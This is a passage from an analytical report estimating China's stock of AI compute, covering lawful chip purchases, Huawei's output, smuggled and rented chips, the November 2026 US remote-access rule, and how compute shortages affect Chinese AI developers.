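Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to about 14%, mostly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold up to the end of 2025. It counts Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China, but not smuggled chips, chips rented abroad or chips made by Huawei's smaller Chinese rivals. Zakaria's higher estimate includes all of these.

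| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Counted in Epoch AI's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Yes |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Only Huawei's 701,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million | No |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | No |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

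Lawful purchases and Huawei's chips together come to about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, or 5.8% of the 20 million sold worldwide. This is close to Epoch AI's figure, but the match is weak confirmation because Zakaria took the numbers for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei largely from Epoch AI. Huawei's rivals add about 204,000, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head with 70,500 and Cambricon with 44,000. Zakaria did not subtract chips that have burned out.

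Chinese official figures are a more independent check, although they are given in exaflops. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a count of 788 exaflops for June 2025, presented at a Chinese conference, and a forecast by the research firm IDC of 1,037 by the end of that year. An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second, measured here in 16-bit arithmetic, so these figures equal about 800,000 and 1.05 million H100-equivalents. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a government speech that gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the speaker also meant 16-bit arithmetic. Zakaria's count of the chips that China made and bought openly, 1.36 million, falls between the two figures for the end of 2025.

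The day after Zakaria's article, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, which Nick Corvino had made separately by counting work instead of chips. Corvino estimated how much computing China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generators and surveillance need, and how much its developers use for training:

1. Running models for all these uses would keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Chips that serve users sit idle part of the time, and Corvino assumed they work 55% of it, which implies 431,000 chips.
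2. Training takes about 298 million H100-hours a year. If training chips run for four months of the year at 80% utilisation, this implies another 128,000.
3. The two add up to about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are at work at any moment, because many are in transit, newly installed, in reserve or between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

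Zakaria's total and Corvino's agree almost exactly. Zakaria took this as a sign that both may be on the right track, while Corvino warned that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The agreement is probably luck, because Corvino's result would double to 5.6 million if the 20% figure were 10%, and fall to 1.9 million if it were 30%.

The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes spare chips for quiet hours and for the gaps between training runs, yet Corvino divided it by a share meant to account for all idle chips. On Corvino's figures, an average of only about 271,000 H100-equivalents are in use at any moment (237,000 serving users and 34,000 training). Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million. But Corvino based the training figure on the disclosed run of DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, and 298 million hours would cover fewer than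 four runs of 10^26 operations. Chinese developers may well use more now. The demand-side estimate shows that a stock in the low millions is plausible, but it can't narrow Zakaria's range.

### Measuring Huawei's Horinger site from satellite images

National totals do not show how many chips are in one place, and a large training run needs them close together. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the campus's size without access to the site.

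They started by estimating how much heat the buildings can remove, since almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Commercial satellite images show the cooling towers and chillers on the roofs, and the number, type and size of these units indicate their cooling capacity. The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings. One zone has few cooling units, so its buildings are unlikely to hold AI chips, which use far more power than ordinary servers. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

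Cottier and Bye judged which buildings were running by looking for vapour above the towers and the coloured ghosting that moving fans leave in satellite images. Three of the four buildings showed such signs by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in its data centre directory, gives 170 megawatts for those three. This is less than the cooling could support because Epoch AI multiplied capacity by 76%, the share of racks reported as occupied in the surrounding district.

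The images don't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after its sale. They estimated that Horinger has 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. If Colossus 2 held only Nvidia chips of the B200 class, it would have about four times as many chips as Horinger, each about three and a half times as fast.

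The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. The estimate could be off because the occupancy rate describes a whole district, and Huawei's own buildings might be fuller or emptier. Some of the racks could hold ordinary servers, and a building with its fans turning may still be partly empty. Huawei may also have given the site newer or older chips than the sales dates suggest. As a check, the estimate would put about 11% of all the 910Cs sold so far at Horinger, which is plausible for a flagship site.

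The 7% also depends on Horinger being typical of China's biggest sites. Cottier and Bye searched the main data centre hubs and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it, one of them Huawei's campus at Wuhu. Such a search works best for commercial sites that companies announce or local officials report, and it might miss a military one. But satellite images provide a check on announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that official timelines and company statements for sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee did not always match the activity on the ground.

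Horinger is much smaller than Colossus 2, but less than half of it, at 35% utilisation, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. It is less certain that Huawei's software could keep that many chips working together for three months, given DeepSeek's experience.

### What Chinese firms bought under licence

The H20 was by far the largest lawful purchase by number of chips. Zakaria estimates that Chinese buyers took about 1.5 million of them before the United States stopped sales in April 2025, but they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. That unit undervalues the H20 for running models, so the lawful stock would be more useful to a thief with stolen weights than the table indicates.

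The H200 would add more compute per chip, and the United States has been willing to allow its sale to China since December 2025, but deliveries have been tiny. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). The following month, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which carried a Reuters summary of a Financial Times story, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, though the United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000.

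Beijing accounts for much of the difference. Chinese companies must apply to their own government, stating how many chips they want and why, and The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) put the likely total below 200,000. According to the Financial Times, Chinese regulators want companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, so that domestic chipmakers keep their customers, and have told them they may ship the chips to Hong Kong. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no revenue from data centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's November filing.

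The 20,000 H200s reported so far equal about 2% of Huawei's output for 2026, and even 200,000 would equal less than a quarter of it. Part of China's shortage is now its own choice, because Beijing could have let its companies buy all the H200s that Washington would license. Its decision not to do so suggests that either the shortage hurts less than American accounts imply or Beijing accepts it for the sake of its chip industry.

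### Whether the controls speed up China's chip industry

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, and other critics argue that the controls are self-defeating. They say that without American competition, Chinese chipmakers gain customers, revenue and developers who have to learn their products, so a rule that reduces China's compute today could increase it later. Nvidia had sales to gain from looser rules, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. If the critics are right, China also has less reason to steal weights, because a state that expects plenty of its own chips can plan to train its own models.

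During 2025, after H20 sales stopped, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new AI compute in China, at least on paper. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to rise from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. It also describes how a shortage could improve Huawei's software, because Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips push Ascend chips hard and report the faults they find. Huawei can then fix those faults and learn what its next chip should do. Nvidia's software improved in the same way as Nvidia worked with American AI companies.

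Export controls also limit how many chips China can make, because they cover the tools and memory that chipmakers need as well as finished chips. Losing American competition raises demand for Huawei's Ascend chips, but Huawei still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to finish them. About half of the 1.5 million Ascends planned for 2026 use slower memory, about a third depend on foreign HBM, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

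That forecast already assumes rapid growth, using SemiAnalysis's projection that CXMT will raise its monthly HBM wafer starts from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Nvidia's lead in usable memory would shrink from 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's chips also do more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory, and Epoch AI expects that advantage to grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two puts Nvidia's total computing power at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. By then Huawei's slower chips would hold it back nearly as much as its memory shortage. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models, and there Huawei would reach about 3% of Nvidia's 2028 output.

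Huawei has made its roadmap for faster chips more ambitious. Epoch AI's main study interpreted the roadmap as a doubling of speed in each of the next two generations, the Ascend 960 and 970. After Huawei announced an accelerated plan in September, Somala and Bye (2026) summarised the study in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and gave the target as a sevenfold gain over two generations. Part of that gain comes from designing the chips for lower-precision arithmetic, which a count of 8-bit speed may not fully capture. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia until 2030. In the longer term, Huawei plans to speed up its chips by stacking logic dies on top of each other, but not in the Ascend line until 2030.

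Judging the critics' argument also requires knowing what would have happened without the controls, and the H200 offers partial evidence. When Washington relaxed its rules, Beijing rationed the chips to protect Huawei and its Chinese rivals, so selling more American chips would not necessarily have slowed China's push for its own. The controls may still have contributed to that push, since years of restrictions gave Beijing good reason to distrust American supply. Epoch AI forecasts in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years, which leaves Beijing with a reason to ration.

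The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Three million H200s also equal about three years of Huawei's output at the 2028 rate Epoch AI projects from Chinese HBM. To leave China with less compute overall, those sales would have to reduce Chinese production by more than the equivalent of three million H200s. A reduction that large is possible over a decade or more, but it seems unlikely within the few years in which a model stolen today would still be worth running.

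## Counting smuggled chips and chips rented abroad

Just over half of Zakaria's 2.8 million H100-equivalents are chips that smugglers took into China or that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Smugglers don't publish sales figures, and cloud companies rarely say who rents their machines, so analysts have to guess the total from the few known transactions. Their ranges are therefore much wider than those for chips that Huawei makes or Nvidia sells under licence.

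### From known cases to a total

A smuggling trade leaves traces, such as indictments, missing stock and sellers who talk to reporters. The simplest estimate adds up the chips in the known cases, discounts the sum because some allegations are wrong, and scales it up for the cases that nobody has found:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of the trade detected

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate. Its median is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the AI compute inside China and about 3% of the world's.

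Epoch AI began its count of smuggled chips with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. Together they allege that about 157,000 chips were diverted, with the combined computing power of some 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power.

| Alleged source | Chips | H100-equivalents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | 80,000 | 141,000 | US indictment of employees |
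| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Press reports of a gap between imports and stock |
| Ten smaller cases | 29,000 | 28,000 | Court documents and press reports |

In the largest case, the US Justice Department accused several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment gives a specific figure for shipments to China only for April and May 2025, when it alleges that $510 million of servers arrived. It also alleges that most of the servers went to China and that the front company could not store or use what it bought. Epoch AI therefore counted between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

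Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's inventory of the company's sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China or may be somewhere Nvidia did not look, and Epoch AI's range for how many of them were smuggled starts at zero. The evidence is much firmer in a smaller case, in which a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that investigators believe reached China. In another case, Singapore police arrested three men in February 2025 over servers containing Nvidia chips that went on to Malaysia, according to a brief from the research institute Pacific Forum.

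A simplified version of Epoch AI's calculation shows why the range is so wide. If three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, the alleged total falls from about 280,000 H100-equivalents to 190,000. Epoch AI's median guess is that 80% of such reporting is accurate, which leaves about 150,000. If investigators detect a quarter of the trade, the true total is about 600,000. If they detect 10%, it is 1.5 million, and if they detect 80%, it is 190,000. In the full calculation, Epoch AI repeatedly drew random values for every input and got a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

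Nobody has measured the detection rate, which matters more than any other input. Epoch AI's median of 25% draws on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It reasoned that chip smuggling is detected more often than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The size of the two largest cases may also suggest a high rate, since huge orders attract attention and investigators could have missed most of the smugglers but still seen most of the chips. But those cases could equally be a small sample of many large schemes. Epoch AI gives the top of its range as 80% in the main text and 60% in a footnote. Using 60% would raise the low end of the estimate of smuggled chips without changing the middle much.

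Epoch AI made a second estimate from grey-market sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers can advertise. Press investigations in 2024 found between 70 and 100 sellers. Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 that year, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips. Near the middle of both ranges, about 75 sellers moving 1,600 chips each would account for 120,000 chips. Because some buyers arrange their own imports, Epoch AI assumed that dealers handle about 82% of the chips, which raises the total to about 145,000.

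The estimate allowed for much larger sellers during part of 2025, because the Financial Times had reported that dealers in China sold more than $1 billion of banned chips in the three months after Washington stopped H20 sales. One dealer sold almost $400 million worth. The median estimate for the two years is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The 660,000 estimate combines the two results, with more weight on the one from indictments and missing stock. Combining them narrowed the range and put its lower end at 290,000, higher than the lower end of either method alone. The narrower range is justified if the two methods' errors are unrelated. But the methods share some sources, including five of the smaller cases and much of the reporting, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range. Smuggled chips would be about a fifth of the compute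 inside China at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end.

Two earlier estimates are lower but overlap with this one. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Zakaria extended their figure to 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI's total has about 23% more chips than Zakaria's but 47% more computing power, because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s. The evidence supports that assumption. The Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after chip on the grey market, and the Supermicro indictment and the reporting on Megaspeed also point to newer chips. Because Zakaria and Epoch AI both borrowed from Grunewald and Fist's model, the three estimates don't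 confirm one another.

Epoch AI estimates that three times as much compute was smuggled in 2025 as in 2024, which is consistent with smuggling growing when the rules tighten. It declined to predict 2026. Washington has loosened some of the rules on paper, and investigators have broken up several large operations.

### What trade records add

Customs statistics can help detect smuggling even when no one is caught. A shipment between two countries should appear as an export in one country's records and as an import in the other's. Smugglers have a reason to disguise controlled servers when exporting them, but less reason when the servers enter China, because Chinese law doesn't enforce American export rules. Smuggling should therefore make China's recorded imports exceed the matching exports in other countries' records.

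Epoch AI reported on 17 September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to the group's research index, *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI called the gap "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, which is a weaker claim than saying that smugglers moved them. At the price of about $18,000 per H100-equivalent implied by the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

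In *No Red Flags*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 4 December 2026, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, and that at least $11 billion of the trade was visible in public statistics for 2026. AI companies often describe the size of their computing fleets by electrical power, measured in gigawatts. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and at the same ratio 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.4 million. That is twice Epoch AI's median for smuggling and near the top of its range, although SemiAnalysis had nearly another year of shipments to count.

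Customs records also differ for innocent reasons. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to a buyer in Malaysia, who later sells it to a Chinese company, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China, and this difference in bookkeeping could produce such a gap even if every sale were legal. The Malaysian gap could have a similar cause, if Malaysian factories sent servers to China through Hong Kong or Singapore. Import values also usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, but these add only a small percentage.

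Another problem is that the customs category covers both AI servers and ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge this and use price to tell the two apart. Servers that China imports from Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server, and the average jumped in 2026. These prices are good evidence that many are AI servers, but they don't prove that the servers are restricted. Before April 2025 Chinese companies could lawfully buy servers full of H20s, which may account for part of the Malaysian gap. Lawful sales explain much less of the 2026 figure. The 20,000 or so H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August would fill about 2,500 eight-chip servers, worth roughly $1 billion at $400,000 each.

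The 1.5-gigawatt estimate is harder to assess. SemiAnalysis derives it partly from private supply-chain data that it sells to subscribers. The firm compares the chips that leave factories with those that turn up in data centres outside China, so any chip it failed to find elsewhere would look like a chip in China. The estimate is a sign that the true figure may lie in the upper half of Epoch AI's range, but it can't replace a calculation that others can check.

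These figures measure overlapping things, so adding them would count many of the same chips more than once.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 660,000 H100-equivalents | All smuggling into China, including an allowance for undetected cases | Through 2025 |
| $3.2 billion | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records for servers | 2024 and 2025 |
| More than 1.5 gigawatts | Restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | Up to late 2026 |
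| About $11 billion | The part of that trade visible in public statistics | 2026 |

Epoch AI's 660,000 already includes an allowance for chips that passed through Malaysia undetected. The chips missing from Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres could be counted in both the list of cases and the customs gap. SemiAnalysis's estimate in gigawatts would include any chips in the other three rows that reached China. Epoch AI's median is the best single number for the stock at the end of 2025, because its method is public and it uses the same unit as the rest of the count. Using it instead of Zakaria's 452,000 raises China's total from 2.8 million to about 3.05 million H100-equivalents.

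Epoch AI's database of AI chip imports, which combines customs records with Chinese production, roughly matches this count. Epoch estimates that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. The chips that China bought legally, made or smuggled in total about 2 million H100-equivalents, also about 10% of the 20 million sold worldwide through 2025.

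### Training on chips in another country

Developers routinely send data and code to a cloud company's data centre, run the training there and download the finished weights. A developer in Shanghai can therefore train a model on chips that never enter China. Using a data centre in Malaysia or Japan is almost as easy as using one across town, because no user is waiting for an answer during training.

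Companies have also done this without relying on the network. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of training data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's trade ministry was verifying the story.

In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the new computing capacity there under contracts of five to seven years. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have tried to get restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

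Each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the Tencent deal alone covers some 38,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the number needed to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days at 35% utilisation. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy a single B200 could therefore rent enough of them from one supplier to train a model on the scale of the 2026 Claudes.

The companies were following the law. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and 2014 that export rules do not apply to the sale of computing capacity over a network. A data centre abroad could buy controlled chips and let a Chinese customer use them, because no chip went to China.

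Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China and their foreign subsidiaries have needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world. Some companies doubted that this still applied after the Trump administration dropped the diffusion framework, but the bureau confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to own the chips, but its Malaysian landlord could own them and rent them to it.

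Estimates of how many chips Chinese companies rent vary even more than estimates of smuggling. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set a lower limit of 670,000 H100-equivalents, drawn from press investigations of Chinese companies' rentals, and an upper limit of about 9 million. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services left about 16 million, and subtracting the chips that cloud companies had set aside for leading American AI developers left 11 million. A closer look at Nvidia's smaller customers removed about 2 million more.

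Chinese firms could rent the full 9 million only if nobody else wanted them, and banks, universities and software companies rent most of these machines. King thinks the real figure is probably close to 670,000 if the reports are accurate. Zakaria's estimate of 1.03 million is not far off. The reported deals leave out rentals that never reach the press, but they may also overstate the compute that Chinese firms use, because a contract can cover chips that the provider has yet to install.

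In principle, analysts could estimate how much computing China rents abroad by taking the total its AI industry uses and subtracting what the chips inside the country supply. ChinaTalk suggested using Corvino's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents this way. Subtracting the roughly 2 million that China bought, made and smuggled leaves about 800,000, which is plausible. But Corvino's assumption that 20% of chips are in use at any moment is a guess, and if the share were 30%, the remainder would be negative.

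The count also has to separate smuggled chips from rented ones. If the chips missing from Megaspeed's sites are still in Southeast Asia, serving Chinese customers from a building that Nvidia didn't inspect, they count as rented.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting these rentals, and it took effect on publication three days later. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so the government can revise it after hearing comments.

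The main provision, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the data centre will supply a "significant" volume of computing to a company based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

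The threshold is 12 million points of processing performance, the speed score the government has used for chips since 2022. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million points with roughly 50,000 H100s, so 12 million is about 760 H100s. At 35% utilisation, that many chips would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. Repeating DeepSeek-R1's training would take them nearly six months, and a run of 10^26 operations would take more than twelve years. The threshold is therefore low enough to stop frontier training at any single provider.

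Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the threshold applies to all the data centres in a network that share work as a single system, so a customer can't stay under it by renting a little in each. An operator that bought its chips for other customers also needs a licence before it turns a significant share over to a Chinese one. Sites that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one face "future export restrictions".

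The second provision covers smuggling. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the government considers likely smuggling routes. The government can add other countries, and it threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip rules. A third provision makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced processors made by foreign factories.

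The rule has two large exceptions. Companies with an American parent don't need a licence for chips going to the five countries if the seller reports the shipments. The limit on renting doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses videos for social media users or products for online shoppers. The bureau says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

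The second exception could help ByteDance a lot, because its business depends on recommendations. The company could keep renting chips abroad for recommendations and use more of its chips in China to train language models. The rule would then slow its training by less than expected from the number of chips it rents.

The rule also formally rescinded most of the 2025 diffusion framework, including its export classification for model weights. The same rule therefore restricted Chinese companies' access to computing and removed the only specific US control on exporting closed weights. Removing that control has little practical effect, since the government never enforced the framework.

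The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects companies to contest the threshold and how it combines linked data centres. The firm also calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", and those claims affect multi-year contracts that Chinese companies have already signed. The bureau will review licence applications case by case, so the rule's effect will depend on how many it approves. The rule also leaves a gap for chips inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres there and use them from abroad, and an export rule is poorly suited to chips that never leave the country.

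Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation from Congress, including the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote access. That authority would help if a court decided that renting out a chip is not an export, as the bureau itself used to say. They also list the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

The Megaspeed case suggests that enforcement has been weaker than the rules. US officials were investigating the company for supplying American computing to Chinese customers. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, traced the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer under US scrutiny, and Megaspeed had imported hardware of the same value. But the Commerce Department reportedly paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department, and a proposal to blacklist the company stalled for months.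 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) recounts these reports and says that the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its Entity List on 23 November, after a scandal drew public attention to the case. Suppliers generally need a licence to send American technology to listed entities.

Companies reacted to the November rule before any deadline had passed. Nanos and colleagues cite a South Korean newspaper report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

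### How enforcement changes the value of a theft

The argument's first premise, that export controls limit a rival's chips, is weaker than it appears from the text of the rules, because Chinese companies also use smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. These made up about 1.7 million of the 3.05 million H100-equivalents the companies could use at the end of 2025, and many were newer and faster than anything China could make or lawfully buy. A state with that much compute has less need to steal a model, because its companies can come closer to training one as good.

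Stricter enforcement would reduce only future smuggling, because chips already in China would keep working until they failed. It could end access to rented chips sooner, because they are in data centers abroad, and an operator that wants to keep buying from Nvidia can end the contract. If every rental stopped, Chinese companies would have about 2 million H100-equivalents left.

The remaining chips would still be enough for today's training runs, since a run of 10^26 operations would occupy less than 2% of them for 90 days. But a run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations, Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large model, would take 27% of them for the same period, up from 18% with the rentals included. The loss would be worse for Tencent or Alibaba than these national shares imply, because they would lose chips in large connected groups, which are the hardest to replace at home.

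Rented chips are also a poor place to run a stolen model. The operator controls the building and may be an American company or depend on American suppliers, so a state that ran stolen weights there would expose them to the people most likely to report the theft. The chips a thief could safely use are mostly inside China. A rule against rentals therefore reduces a rival's ability to train a frontier model much more than its ability to run a stolen one, which makes theft more attractive compared with training. Stopping smuggling reduces both abilities, because chips in China can be used for either.

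## Checking whether the shortage holds Chinese models back

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had about 3 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled and rented chips, and American companies had several times as many. But a developer can be short of chips and still train good models, so testing the second premise requires looking at what Chinese developers say and how far their models trail American ones.

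### Where Chinese developers run short

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In November 2025 Tencent told investors that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because of the supply of AI chips. Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of the team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research on its next models. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%. Tang Jie of Z.ai, whom Epoch AI quoted in April 2026, suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

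Executives may have a motive to complain about chips, because a company that wants Beijing's permission to import Nvidia hardware benefits from stressing what it lacks. But complaining also admits weakness to customers and investors, and the companies' behaviour supports some of the complaints. DeepSeek, for example, went back to Nvidia chips after failing to train its R2 model on Huawei's.

Lin's point about customers fits a wider pattern. Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), a Chinese article about American AI specialists' visits to 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies, reports that more than half of China's AI compute goes to running models for consumer and business services such as ByteDance's Doubao chatbot. It estimates that Chinese services processed 9 quadrillion tokens in February 2026, more than twice as many as the main Western suppliers. MiniMax and Z.ai, by contrast, spent far more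 on research and development than on serving users. Demand from users therefore takes computing power away from research mainly at the large companies, which have the most chips.

Chan, an analyst who testified to a US House committee in April 2026, said that limited capital, as well as export controls, constrained Chinese AI companies, particularly startups. Alibaba, one of the richest, planned to invest $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If the controls ended, most Chinese developers would still buy fewer chips than their American rivals.

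The November 2026 rule on rented chips prompted new warnings. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) reported that fallout from the scandal over Nvidia chips reaching China could slow Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quoted the telecom analyst Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much. The concession is notable because it appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper that usually emphasises Chinese progress. Another analyst told the paper that companies planning to run models on Nvidia's H200 would have to revise their plans after shipments stopped.

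China's commerce ministry objected that the rule disrupted normal trade. All these comments came within two weeks of the rule. A large training run takes months, so any effect on Chinese models is unlikely to appear before 2027.

### Compute per developer

A developer trains with the chips it can get, so comparing compute by company is more useful for judging models than comparing it by country. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected in late 2026 that the five largest American developers will average about ten times the compute of the five largest Chinese ones. Rented chips improve ByteDance's relative position. The gap is larger for small Chinese developers. Epoch AI calculated that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

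The gap between the two countries is slightly smaller. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, puts the American advantage at nine to one. Huxiu puts it at eight to one for compute that developers can deploy. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, which implies roughly seven to one. The three estimates are close, though they cover different chips at different dates.

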